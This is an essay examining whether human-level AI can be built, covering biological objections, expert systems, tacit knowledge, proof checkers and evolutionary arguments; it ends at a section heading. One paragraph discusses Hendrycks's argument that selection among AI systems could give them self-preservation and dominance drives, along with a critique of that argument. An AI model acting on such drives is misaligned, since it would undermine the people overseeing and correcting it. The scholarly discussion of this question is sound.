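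Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a large world. In a small world, such as a game of chess, every problem has a definite starting point, a definite target and a finite set of possibilities to search. In a large world, information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this, because of a regress. To limit its search, a program must pick out the relevant features of the situation, but finding them is itself a search that needs limits, and so on.

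The point about hardware seems the weakest of these. A deaf person with a cochlear implant hears through an engineered device and is no less intelligent for it. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's language models already have general intelligence, and it mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, a reader commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objects that Hawking was still an embodied human being who acted for himself. That is fair, but the objection then depends on Hawking acting for himself, and how the signals got in and out no longer matters.

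A bacterium would face the same regress, so the argument would count against living things too. Jaeger says that a bacterium copes because it has evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins. So the regress stops wherever an earlier process has built in a way to pick out what is relevant. Evolution did this for the bacterium, and training can do it for a program, as the junk-mail filter's weights record which words matter. Jaeger could reply that the filter will never process anything except words. That is true, but filters are a poor guide to how far a program can go beyond its first categories, which depends on what its makers let it observe and try.

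As for the seven marks, nobody can define common sense precisely, and that counts heavily against a system built from written rules. It counts much less against a trained system, whose makers no more need a definition than parents do when they pass common sense on to a child. Jaeger answers that a trained system will only mimic common sense, because it picks up relations between words without any contact with the things the words stand for. He accepts that mimicry can outdo people at many well-defined tasks, but predicts that algorithms cannot compete with people where a situation is ambiguous or calls for common sense. That prediction is about performance, so machines could prove it wrong. Johnson reports for the University of California that Chen and colleagues set a standard that includes competent creative and practical reasoning, and judge that the best language models already meet it.

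Jaeger predicts that if anyone makes an AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory, and Roli and colleagues likewise leave room for robots made from living cells. If they are right, engineers have been working with the wrong material, but it doesn't follow that an evolved intelligence is beyond human capability.

### What "not computable" means

Roli also co-wrote a more careful version of the case. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) separates three things people may mean when they say that life is not computable. The first is that no algorithm can generate what a living thing does, so simulation may fail in principle. The second is that no finite formal system captures everything about a living thing. The third is that computation fails to explain a living thing, even if a program predicts it successfully.

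Roli and colleagues made the claim about generating behaviour in 2022. Rubin and colleagues use "non-computable" for something closer to the claim about explanation. They hold that no algorithm can exhaustively describe how an organism produces the conditions of its own existence, but that this does not rule out simulating particular aspects of organisms. For an engineer, this is much weaker than the claim about behaviour, because someone building an intelligent machine needs it to behave in certain ways and does not need to explain life.

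Rubin and colleagues do defend one argument for the stronger claim, though they call their conclusions here provisional. The argument goes back to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. If every computation must stop after a finite number of steps, they say, then no computation can have organisational closure, because checking that all the loops close would mean solving the halting problem. They describe living systems as processes that never halt. But much ordinary software never halts either, such as the program that controls a set of traffic lights, and Roli and colleagues expressly counted such programs as algorithms. So the argument cannot support Roli and colleagues' earlier conclusion.

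Some language models now keep memories from one conversation to the next, use tools and respond to the results, and acquire stable tendencies from training on human feedback. Rubin and colleagues accept that these features partly mimic closure. But they argue that the objectives, training, computers and electricity still come from outside, and that the loops carry information without rebuilding whatever makes them possible. All this is true, and it shows that a language model does not sustain itself. It implies a limit on intelligence only if we also assume that intelligence requires goals of one's own and that only a self-sustaining thing can have them.

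### Goals from training and goals from selection

Jaeger says that nobody told organisms to try to stay alive, but evolution gave them that drive. Bacteria swim towards food because those that swam the wrong way left fewer descendants. Neither a bacterium nor a chess program chose its goal. In both cases, an earlier process outside the individual shaped the mechanism that pursues the goal.

Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd for the shepherds' benefit, but the urge to herd is still the dog's own. This is a problem for the possible reply that, because a programmer has purposes and selection does not, only the program serves somebody else.

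Jaeger's better answer is that a sheepdog also has a life to lose. An organism that stops maintaining itself falls apart, so success and failure matter to it. Anyone can store a program, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it runs. This difference is real, and perhaps the most important one Jaeger identifies, but it is hard to see how it limits what a program can do. People put great effort into goals that do nothing for their survival. A mathematician can tell which lemma is relevant to a proof without being in any danger, because the aim of proving the theorem makes it relevant. Likewise, the aim of opening the coconut makes hardness relevant to the robot, whoever supplied the aim.

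Roli and colleagues add that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, while an organism's actions come partly from its own history and organisation. Their description of algorithms fits a pocket calculator better than a trained system, which answers the same question differently after different training. The trained system's weights are a product of its history, even though it did not build the chips that store them.

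The contrast with organisms also hides differences among trained systems. The philosopher Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, a system receives the right answer to each example, as the junk-mail filter did. In reinforcement learning, it acts, receives rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them over a series of actions. A cleaning robot trained this way might push a chair aside, which earns no reward, to reach the dirt underneath. It uses one action to improve its position for the next, which Butlin considers enough for minimal agency. Jaeger means more than this by agency, but he would have to say what the extra part adds to a machine's ability to get things done.

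Training and selection may well give AI systems goals unlike those of evolved creatures. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich criticise the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection among AI systems will give them the same drives as evolved creatures, such as self-preservation and dominance. They point out that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that it matters how far someone directs them from above. If they are right, a highly capable machine might have no wish to survive. Jaeger would agree that a machine could lack this wish, but he thinks general intelligence cannot exist without it.

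### Whether intelligence needs goals of its own

Chen and colleagues say that general intelligence does not require acting unprompted. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers only when asked. An essay also titled *The Selfish Machine* makes the general point that two equally clever beings could want quite different things, or nothing.

Conner finds the comparison with the oracle too hasty. He thinks it plausible that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge between fields, form new goals when something unexpected happens, and pursue those goals flexibly. An oracle that only answers questions need never do the last two. Work in the world can require new goals, as when a plumber comes to mend a tap and finds the floor rotten. But the plumber works out the new goal from the state of the floor and the original goal, which came from the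 customer. Setting intermediate goals is a skill that a machine could have without wanting anything for itself. AI agents that write software already break a request into steps.

A machine of this sort would not decide, unprompted, what is worth doing. Jaeger and Roli and colleagues count that ability as part of general intelligence. If the term includes it, the machine falls short however well it performs. If AGI means matching people across cognitive tasks, it is less clear that the machine falls short, because someone can always ask it what is worth doing and judge its answer as they would a colleague's.

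The wanting these biologists mean does not require consciousness, since they attribute it to bacteria. Whether a machine could have experiences is a separate question from whether it could be intelligent. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) argue in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be* that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. Fleming thinks they separate intelligence from experience too sharply, because they count every function a system performs as intelligence. But even if Seth, Block and Tononi are right, a machine without experience could still perform all those functions.

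Roli and colleagues raise one more objection to their own case, which they call quite serious, that perhaps no observation could distinguish a true agent from a sophisticated algorithm that mimics one. If so, they admit, their argument may have no practical importance. They reply that their account of agency explains more than the alternative does, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason for a biologist to prefer their account, but it doesn't help an engineer work out whether a machine can do a certain job, unless the job requires the machine to keep itself alive.

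## The case that knowledge and reasoning can be coded

Jaeger thinks that people can properly formalise reasoning, problem solving and part of learning, but none of the other marks of general intelligence. The founders of artificial intelligence expected to formalise all of intelligence. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues wanted ten men to spend two months testing the Dartmouth conjecture, that people can describe intelligence well enough for a machine to simulate it. They suspected that the computers of the day were too slow and had too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

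McCarthy and colleagues also speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules of reasoning and conjecture. Someone who learns the word "widow", for example, would gain a rule for inferring "Mary's husband has died" from "Mary is a widow". They admitted that nobody had stated this idea precisely or worked out examples. Their list of topics also included networks of artificial neurons, so the proposal did not commit the field to written rules, but most of the best-known programs of the next three decades used such rules.

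Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who both came to Dartmouth, later gave the idea its best-known form. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), describes what they call a physical symbol system, a machine that arranges symbols into expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, such as ink marks or electric charges. The system can create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on it. For example, an entry in a phone's calendar designates a meeting, because the entry makes the phone ring when the meeting is due.

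Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hypothesised that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for acting with general intelligence. They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. If both claims are true, a human being is a symbol system made of cells, and a programmer who wants to build another can ignore the cells. Evolution's design would matter only at the level of symbols, where people already write programs.

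Newell and Simon said that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could settle it. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which doctors can use to decide what kind of cause to look for, though they may not find it. Their evidence was the growing range of tasks that programs could do, and psychologists' success in modelling human problem solving as symbol manipulation. They added that no rival theory in psychology had shown how its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. The lack of a rival was a good reason to work on the hypothesis in 1975, but it was weak evidence that the hypothesis was true, because a rival could still appear.

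### Three rules and a chain of inference

An expert system is a written-rule system with two parts. One is a store of if-then rules about some subject, usually taken from interviews with experts. The other is a general program, called the inference engine, that applies the rules. Suppose a landlord wants an expert system to handle complaints about cold flats, and a plumber supplies three rules:

1. If the radiators are cold and the taps run hot, then the fault is in the heating circuit.
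2. If the fault is in the heating circuit and the pump is silent, then the pump has failed.
3. If the pump has failed, then send an engineer with a new pump.

A tenant reports cold radiators, hot taps and a silent pump. The engine compares these facts with the "if" part of each rule. Only rule 1 matches, so the engine adds "the fault is in the heating circuit" to its list of facts. Now rule 2 matches, and the engine adds "the pump has failed". That triggers rule 3, and the engineer sets off with a pump. The engine got from cold radiators to a new pump by chaining the three rules, since no single rule connects the two.

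The engine can also work backwards. To find out whether to send a pump, it starts with rule 3, which depends on whether the pump has failed. Under rule 2, that depends on the heating circuit and the noise, and under rule 1, the heating circuit depends on the radiators and the taps. The tenant therefore has to answer only three questions, about the radiators, the taps and the noise. If the landlord wants to know why an engineer is on the way, the program can list the rules it used.

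The engine contains no rules about plumbing, so anyone could replace the three rules with ones about tax or tropical fish without changing the engine. This made the approach attractive, because if knowledge consists of such rules, people can make a machine more knowledgeable by adding more of them.

### What the programs achieved

By 1956, Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a working theorem-proving program, the Logic Theorist. They tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Much of the time the program worked backwards, like the heating program. To prove a statement B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, and one of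 its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. The three men listed the program as a co-author of their paper on the results, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected.

The Logic Theorist produced the elegant proof, which nobody had written before, by following only rules that people had written. So a machine that only follows written rules can produce something its makers did not know.

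Newell and Simon later argued that all problem solving has this form. Stating a problem means giving a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. In chess, for example, it is easy to test for checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so a player has to try moves and judge them by rough measures. The difficulty is the number of candidates. If a proof takes eight steps and ten rules could apply at each step, there are 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million, sequences to try. A rule of thumb that picks the three most promising rules at each step reduces this to 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561. Newell and Simon thought that the intelligence of a machine with limited resources lies in making such choices well.

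Proofs are an easy case because logic already consists of explicit rules. MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis, a subject where experts rely heavily on experience. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer medicine, reports that MYCIN's knowledge consisted of about 500 rules. The program questioned the doctor about the patient, then listed the bacteria that might be responsible, with its reasons and a recommended treatment.

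Few medical rules are certain, so MYCIN attached a number to each conclusion to show how strongly the evidence supported it. If one finding supported a conclusion with a strength of 0.6 and another with 0.5, MYCIN combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. This is reasonable if the findings are independent, but if both come from the same cause, the formula counts that cause twice. Such errors can build up along a chain of rules, and according to the review, noise from these numbers limited how deeply MYCIN could reason.

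Still, MYCIN did well in an evaluation that Victor Yu and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They collected treatment recommendations for ten cases of meningitis from MYCIN and from nine human sources, including five specialists on the Stanford faculty. Eight outside experts judged each recommendation without knowing which came from the computer. They rated MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 52 of 80 verdicts, or 65 per cent, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five specialists. MYCIN's lead of two verdicts over the best specialist is too small to mean much, but its 500 written rules had clearly reached the level of specialists on this task.

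Doctors never used MYCIN in ordinary practice, and accounts of why differ. *eHealth and mHealth in Antimicrobial Stewardship to Reduce Mortality* mentions the time needed to enter a patient's data, the lack of personal computers, and ethical concerns, none of which is a failure to put medical knowledge into rules. Amsterdam (2023), in *Limiting Antimicrobial Resistance with Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning*, instead says that only a limited number of rules could fit into clinical work, which is closer to a problem with the method itself.

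XCON, unlike MYCIN, was a commercial success. The Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers as collections of parts that customers chose, and orders often left out a cable or included components that did not fit together. The computer scientist John McDermott wrote a program that checked each order, added whatever was missing and worked out where everything should go. When it went into use in 1980, it had fewer than a thousand rules. By 1987, according to a study by Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen, it had more than 6,200, and about half of them changed every year. The company kept releasing new products, and each one could upset rules written for older ones. The researchers found XCON's performance satisfactory, but the program was becoming harder to change.

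The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Lenat thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. A medical program might prescribe treatment for a rusty car if someone typed in its "symptoms", because it lacked the fact that cars do not catch diseases. Lenat's team set out to write down what everyone knows, such as that people stay dead once they die, or that a glass of milk must be kept upright. They soon found that common-sense facts contradict each other unless each comes with a context. For example, there are no vampires in the real world, but Dracula is a vampire in fiction. The team therefore divided the collection into many small contexts, each internally consistent.

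In Communications of the ACM in 2024, the computer scientist Peter Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse wrote that Cyc had 25 million common-sense facts after 40 years, and that even this was not enough to give expert systems the background knowledge that experts have. Denning and Rousse are critics of the whole approach, and Cyc did find paying customers, including hospitals and companies with specialised databases to search. But it never became the general foundation for intelligent programs that Lenat had hoped for. In 2023, shortly before his death, Lenat joined the psychologist Gary Marcus in proposing to combine explicit reasoning like Cyc's with language models.

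### Where the rules ran out

Written rules worked best where the subject was narrow, people had already made most of the knowledge explicit, and the facts changed little. The Logic Theorist's subject had all three advantages. MYCIN's was narrow and changed slowly, and specialists could state enough of what they knew. XCON's was narrow and explicit, since people had designed the parts and written manuals for them. But it kept changing, so the company had to keep updating the rules. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that expert systems worked only in the narrowest applications and that most developers abandoned them for deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

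The heating program shows several of the reasons. If the pump is silent because the tenant has turned the thermostat down, Rule 2 gives the wrong answer, so the plumber adds "unless the thermostat is turned down". But the thermostat may be turned up and have a flat battery, a builder may have cut the cable to the pump, or the tenant may be describing the neighbour's pump. Once someone mentions one of these, the plumber can deal with it without a rule and write one afterwards. However, the list of exceptions has no obvious end. AI researchers call this the qualification problem.

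The rules also rely on the tenant to listen to the pump and decide whether it is silent. To do this itself, a program would have to pick out the pump's hum from traffic, voices and a washing machine, using only a stream of numbers from a microphone. Nobody knows how to write rules for this the way the plumber wrote the other three. The tenant therefore supplies much of the intelligence, as did the doctor who looked at the patient and typed the findings into MYCIN.

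Adding knowledge to a program creates another difficulty, because the program must decide which facts are relevant. Cyc's 25 million facts can be paired in about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> ways. A program that checked a million pairs per second for useful connections would take about ten years to check them all, and many conclusions depend on more than two facts. A person whose kitchen is on fire ignores irrelevant facts, such as the capital of Peru, without having to consider and reject each one. Program designers can add rules about which facts to consider, but the program then has to decide which of those rules are relevant, which is the regress that Jaeger described. Newell and Simon knew that they had not solved this problem. They wrote that how a system finds a suitable way to represent a new problem was still on the frontier of research.

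These failures do not prove that the missing rules cannot exist. Perhaps Cyc needed 250 million facts, or a better way to search the ones it had. But very capable people worked on it seriously for a long time, and their failure is strong evidence that writing out common sense by hand is not a practical way to build a general intelligence. If "writing down evolution's design" means writing out the finished mind as rules, the record supports the claim that people cannot do it with any method they have tried.

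### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Some philosophers had predicted the failure. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a bicycle at a speed *v* and an angle of lean *θ*, the balancing curve has a radius of about

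*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. At half that speed it is under 4 metres. Cyclists behave roughly as if they knew this, yet hardly any of them could state it, and learning the formula would not help a child who keeps falling off.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, used this kind of observation to argue against expert systems. In 1980 they described five levels of skill: beginner, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A beginner follows explicit rules that ignore the situation, like a learner driver who changes gear at a fixed speed. With practice, people stop relying on the rules, and experts simply see what to do. On this view, a programmer who asks experts for their rules will get the ones they followed as beginners, or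 ones they make up to be helpful. The Dreyfus brothers concluded that machines could not become experts, because experts do not rely on rules and machines do not have biological bodies.

Their account fits the history of expert systems quite well, but their conclusion goes too far. Even if the Stanford specialists did not think in rules, MYCIN's rules led to treatments that other experts judged at least as good as theirs. It may be possible to do a task differently from the way people do it. Polanyi's bicycle example supports the same point. The cyclist's knowledge is tacit, but physicists have written down the relation the cyclist follows, and an engineer can use it to build a bicycle that balances itself. So we need to distinguish knowledge that its owner cannot state from knowledge that nobody can state, and both from knowledge that no machine can hold.

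Denning (2027) makes the most recent version of the argument in *Turing's Mistake*, which the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* (2026), quotes at length. Denning names five kinds of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, can play beautifully but cannot tell a pupil how to do it.

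Denning calls the underlying obstacle the representation problem. A computer can work only on data and instructions that someone has encoded in a physical form, such as the charges in a memory chip. Tacit knowledge is hard to encode because people do not know how their bodies hold it or what they would have to measure to reveal it. Denning thinks Cyc confirms that much of what makes people experts "cannot be articulated as propositions". He argues that larger language models will not help, because words only stand for meanings, and those meanings depend on tacit knowledge that the models lack.

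Denning makes the claim more strongly in some writings than in others. *Three AI Futures* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) lists performance skills and common sense among the things that "we do not know how to describe, measure, and represent". This describes present knowledge and leaves open that someone will find out how. The 2024 article with Rousse says only that it "seems unlikely" that language models can infer tacit knowledge from text. The book's claim that the divide between people and machines is uncrossable needs an argument that no method of encoding will ever work.

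### Learning what nobody wrote down

Denning and Rousse give a reason for their doubt. Language models learn from written text, but people are mostly unaware of their tacit knowledge and so cannot write about it. Therefore, Denning and Rousse suggest, the models have nothing to learn it from.

But people's knowledge affects what they write even when they are not writing about it. Native speakers of English say "a big old red barn" and not "a red old big barn". Most could not state a rule for the order of adjectives, yet they follow one when they write, so a large collection of their writing reflects it. Suppose that "old red" occurs 900 times in some collection and "red old" only 4 times, and that other pairs of adjectives are just as lopsided. A program that adjusts its weights to predict the next word in that collection will come to give the usual order a higher probability, even if nobody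 has told it the rule or knows that there is one. If it has also learned to treat words for colour alike and words for age alike, it will do the same for pairs it has not seen.

Recognising faces works in a similar way. People cannot explain how they recognise a friend, but they can pick out the photographs that show her. Engineers can train a system using only the photographs and the names, even though neither they nor the people who labelled the photographs could have supplied the rules it ends up using. In Newell and Simon's terms, people who lack a generator often still have a test, and training can work from the test.

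Denning himself accepts half of this. According to the announcement, he believes that artificial neural networks will form a machine tacit knowledge that people cannot understand, and he says that people and machines are "aliens across an uncrossable divide". But if a network can hold knowledge that nobody can put into words, then being tacit does not stop knowledge from being encoded in a machine. The representation problem must instead be that people's tacit knowledge leaves too little trace in any data a machine could learn from.

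That is a much better objection, but how well it holds up depends on the kind of knowledge. Almost every book contains examples of how adjectives are ordered. Recordings and films capture some of a violinist's skill, but not the pressure of the bow on the string, which has to be measured with a sensor. A farmer's knowledge of which corner of a field floods first may not be recorded anywhere. Denning and Rousse rightly stress that many people's knowledge is never written down. But a new farmhand doesn't know where the field floods either, and learns it by asking, watching or walking across the field in the rain. A machine confined to existing text cannot learn this way, but one with sensors, or with people to question, may be able to.

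Denning also says that a robot cannot grasp how a musician feels while playing, or how the audience feels. This matters for intelligence only if a machine without such feelings would play worse or misjudge what an audience wants to hear. It might play worse if a player needs the feeling to get the phrasing right. But a teacher can correct a pupil's phrasing by ear without feeling what the pupil feels, and a machine could use listeners' reactions to many performances in a similar way.

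Another objection is that language models do not acquire knowledge as people do. Holistic News' *When the Machine Speaks Well but Still Does Not Know* describes a paper by researchers from two universities in Cardiff and University College London. They argue that human knowledge develops through upbringing, education and membership of a community, in which people learn to judge whether information is credible and to admit when they do not know something. Language models go through none of this and tend to answer whether or not they have good grounds. This is a serious fault for anyone relying on the answers, but the difference in upbringing alone does not show that the fault is permanent. Training could in principle reward a system for saying that it does not know, provided that someone can tell when it should.

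### How much of the claim survives

The reply that appeals to training supports the view that a machine can be intelligent, but whether it also supports the view that intelligence can be *coded* depends on what the code was supposed to contain.

Cyc's builders and most people who wrote expert systems thought the code should contain the knowledge itself, in statements a person could read and correct. Engineers who train language models have largely given this up. They do not write the model's knowledge of barns or infections, and usually cannot find where it is stored. To that extent, the critics from Polanyi onwards were right.

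The Dartmouth conjecture is easier to defend. McCarthy and colleagues claimed that people can describe "every aspect of learning" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and a training program is a precise description of a way of learning. They did not claim that people would also have to describe everything the machine learned. But they seem to have been wrong about the main obstacle. Programs that learn from examples have existed since the 1950s, and much of what the early ones lacked was data and computing power.

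The symbol-system hypothesis is harder to assess, because it is not clear whether a neural network is a symbol system. According to *Physical symbol system*, the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau point out that "symbol" might cover any signal in a computer, including the zeros and ones that encode a network's weights. The hypothesis would then mean little more than that intelligence can be digitised. They say that on that reading the claim of sufficiency is hardly worth disputing, except for people who think the mind is non-physical. Jaeger, as well as Landgrebe and Smith, would still dispute it because of what they think living or complex systems can do.

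Newell and Simon wrote that their hypothesis is stronger than the general claim that a computer can carry out any computation someone can specify, because it specifies what kind of organisation an intelligent machine has. In their sense, a symbol designates something, as the word "pump" does in the heating program. A single weight in a network usually designates nothing that anyone can name, so a capable network seems to support the kind of rival theory that was missing in 1975. But training might lead a network to develop something like symbols internally, and language models do much of their harder reasoning by writing out steps in words or program code, which are symbols by any definition. If so, Newell and Simon could have been right that an intelligent system works with symbols but wrong about how people would come to build one. Their claim of sufficiency was only that a symbol system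 *can be organised* to show general intelligence, not that people would have to organise it by hand.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, written rules have become more important as trained systems have improved. A proof checker is a program that decides whether a proof is correct by testing every step against fixed rules of logic. One of the most widely used is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

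Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Under one of Lean's written rules, applying such a function to a proof of A gives a proof of B, and applying it to anything else is an error. This is the ordinary step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", which the heating program also used. Long proofs combine a huge number of such steps. Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final check on each proof, is small enough for experts to examine in full, and other programmers have written independent versions to check its results.

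The Logic Theorist had to find proofs by choosing among a vast number of possible steps, whereas checking a finished proof requires no choices. No program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises, but a program can always check whether a completed proof obeys the rules. A trained system can therefore generate proofs and the written rules can test them, which closely matches Newell and Simon's account of a problem. Trained systems now find proofs of new mathematical results that Lean then confirms.

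The test is needed because a trained system can make a mistake at any point and state it confidently. If each step independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, a 5,000-step proof has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of being free of errors (0.999<sup>5000</sup> ≈ 0.007). A human referee who reads quickly might miss a bad step, but Lean will reject the proof whether a person, a network or a random search produced it. Engineers can also train a system by rewarding it only for proofs that Lean accepts.

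Lean cannot check whether the statement it has verified is the one people intended. In Lean's whole numbers from zero upwards, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. Someone who forgets this may write a formula that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Mathematicians therefore still read the definitions and the final statement themselves to check that they match what they meant.

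## The case that engineers can do what evolution did

Like the doubters, some writers start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. They conclude that people can build a machine of equal intelligence, since engineers have the foresight that evolution lacked.

### Moravec's comparison with flight

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, the roboticist Moravec (1978) compared intelligence with flight. Long before anyone built an aeroplane, birds, bats and insects showed that things heavier than air can fly. Moravec argued that the existence of several intelligent species should likewise give us "great confidence" that engineers can produce intelligence. More generally, he claimed that we should not expect to find anything in nature that is too difficult for human technology to build.

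As a claim about the technology of 1978, the principle was false, because nature was full of living cells and nobody could build one from simple chemicals. If Moravec meant the technology of any future date, the principle may be true, but then he was assuming what he needed to prove.

Moravec also noted that early aircraft designers failed because their engines were too weak for their weight, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He thought AI researchers were struggling with computers about a million times too slow, and that electronics could close the gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned reply to an earlier version of his paper, filed under John McCarthy's initials, argued that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times faster, while existing computers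 could reach it with a good enough program. Computers did become a million times faster over the following decades, and that alone did not make them intelligent. Today's trained systems need enormous computing power, but they also depend on learning methods and datasets that nobody had in 1978.

Flight may also have been easier to reproduce than intelligence. Engineers built aeroplanes without having to evolve them, so people can sometimes take a short cut past evolution. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagines a sceptic before the first aeroplanes who objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers might have to evolve flying machines too, adjusting the plans after each generation of crashes. Aeroplane designers, however, knew what they were trying to improve and could measure it. AI Impacts (2020), for example, compares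 natural and engineered flight by the mass a flyer moves, times the distance, per unit of energy. It notes that this measure leaves out hovering, turning and landing, so an airliner can do well on it without being able to perch on a branch. General intelligence has no agreed measure of this kind, and a doubter can say that machines have matched the abilities that are easy to measure and missed the others.

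### What the success of evolution establishes

Chalmers puts the argument into premises, which in its more careful form are roughly these:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, then people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore people will produce human-level AI before long, unless something stops them from using that ability.

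"Before long" means within centuries, and the exception covers such things as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest.

Masley (2026) defends the word "mechanically" in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*. He complains that many people who accept evolution still talk as if real understanding or creativity were something more than physical parts affecting one another. Natural selection can only use things that affect how well creatures reproduce. If minds had a non-physical ingredient, its effects would have to be strong enough for selection to favour genes that exploit it, yet too weak for any physicist to have detected them. Masley thinks it would be bizarre if evolution had found such an ingredient.

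This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the mind is partly non-physical, but it does not answer Landgrebe and Smith, who agree that brains obey the laws of physics. It supports the claim that matter can be arranged so that it thinks. It does not show that people can find the arrangement, or how many attempts evolution took to find it.

The number of attempts matters because Chalmers's first premise includes the words "without miracles", and he counts an extraordinary amount of luck as a miracle. People who think intelligence was a fluke will therefore reject the premise. Biologists know that intelligence evolved but not how much luck it took, so biology has not established the whole premise.

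Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, make the assumption about luck explicit and distinguish two arguments that use it. The assumption is that because evolution produced human intelligence, producing it was not extremely hard for evolution. According to the argument from problem difficulty, the task therefore cannot be extremely hard for engineers either, so they will probably succeed by one method or another. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the relevant natural selection on a human timescale, so artificial evolution will succeed even if nobody finds a better method.

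The argument from problem difficulty requires engineers to be nearly as good as evolution at designing minds, and we cannot learn from the history of life whether they are. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, someone confident enough in the engineers would not need the argument from evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less ingenuity but a vast amount of computation. Both arguments fail if intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck.

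### Two universes

Imagine two universes, each with a million planets that have life. Evolution produces a civilisation on half of the planets in the easy universe, but on only one planet in the hard universe.

Biologists in every civilisation now study the history of their own planet. In the easy universe, 500,000 teams find that evolution produced intelligence there. In the hard universe, the only team finds the same thing, and the other 999,999 planets have nobody to report that evolution failed. Because of this observation selection effect, a team cannot tell which universe it lives in from evolution's success on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom consider a much harder case, in which only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> produces human-level intelligence, and its inhabitants would also find that evolution had produced it.

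Philosophers disagree about whether the team can learn anything from its own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind. Every civilisation in either universe finds that evolution succeeded, so the finding has a probability of 1 in both. If the team thought the two universes equally likely before, it should still think so.

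Under the *self-indication assumption*, your own existence is also evidence that there are many observers like you. The easy universe has 500,000 times as many civilisations, so the team should now think it 500,000 times as likely as the hard one. In Shulman and Bostrom's harder case the factor is close to 10<sup>1000</sup>, which would outweigh any contrary evidence that biologists could realistically collect. This effect is moderated a little because human beings appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of aliens. The assumption therefore favours worlds where intelligence evolves fairly reliably but not quickly everywhere.

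On the self-indication assumption, then, the possibility that intelligence evolved by luck does little to weaken the evolutionary argument. But the assumption leads to this conclusion with almost no evidence from the fossil record, and it has other consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that there are. It seems unwise to base the case for AGI on such a principle. The self-sampling assumption sets a stricter test, because the answer then depends on evidence that a lucky civilisation would not necessarily find.

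### Octopuses, crows and the age of the Earth

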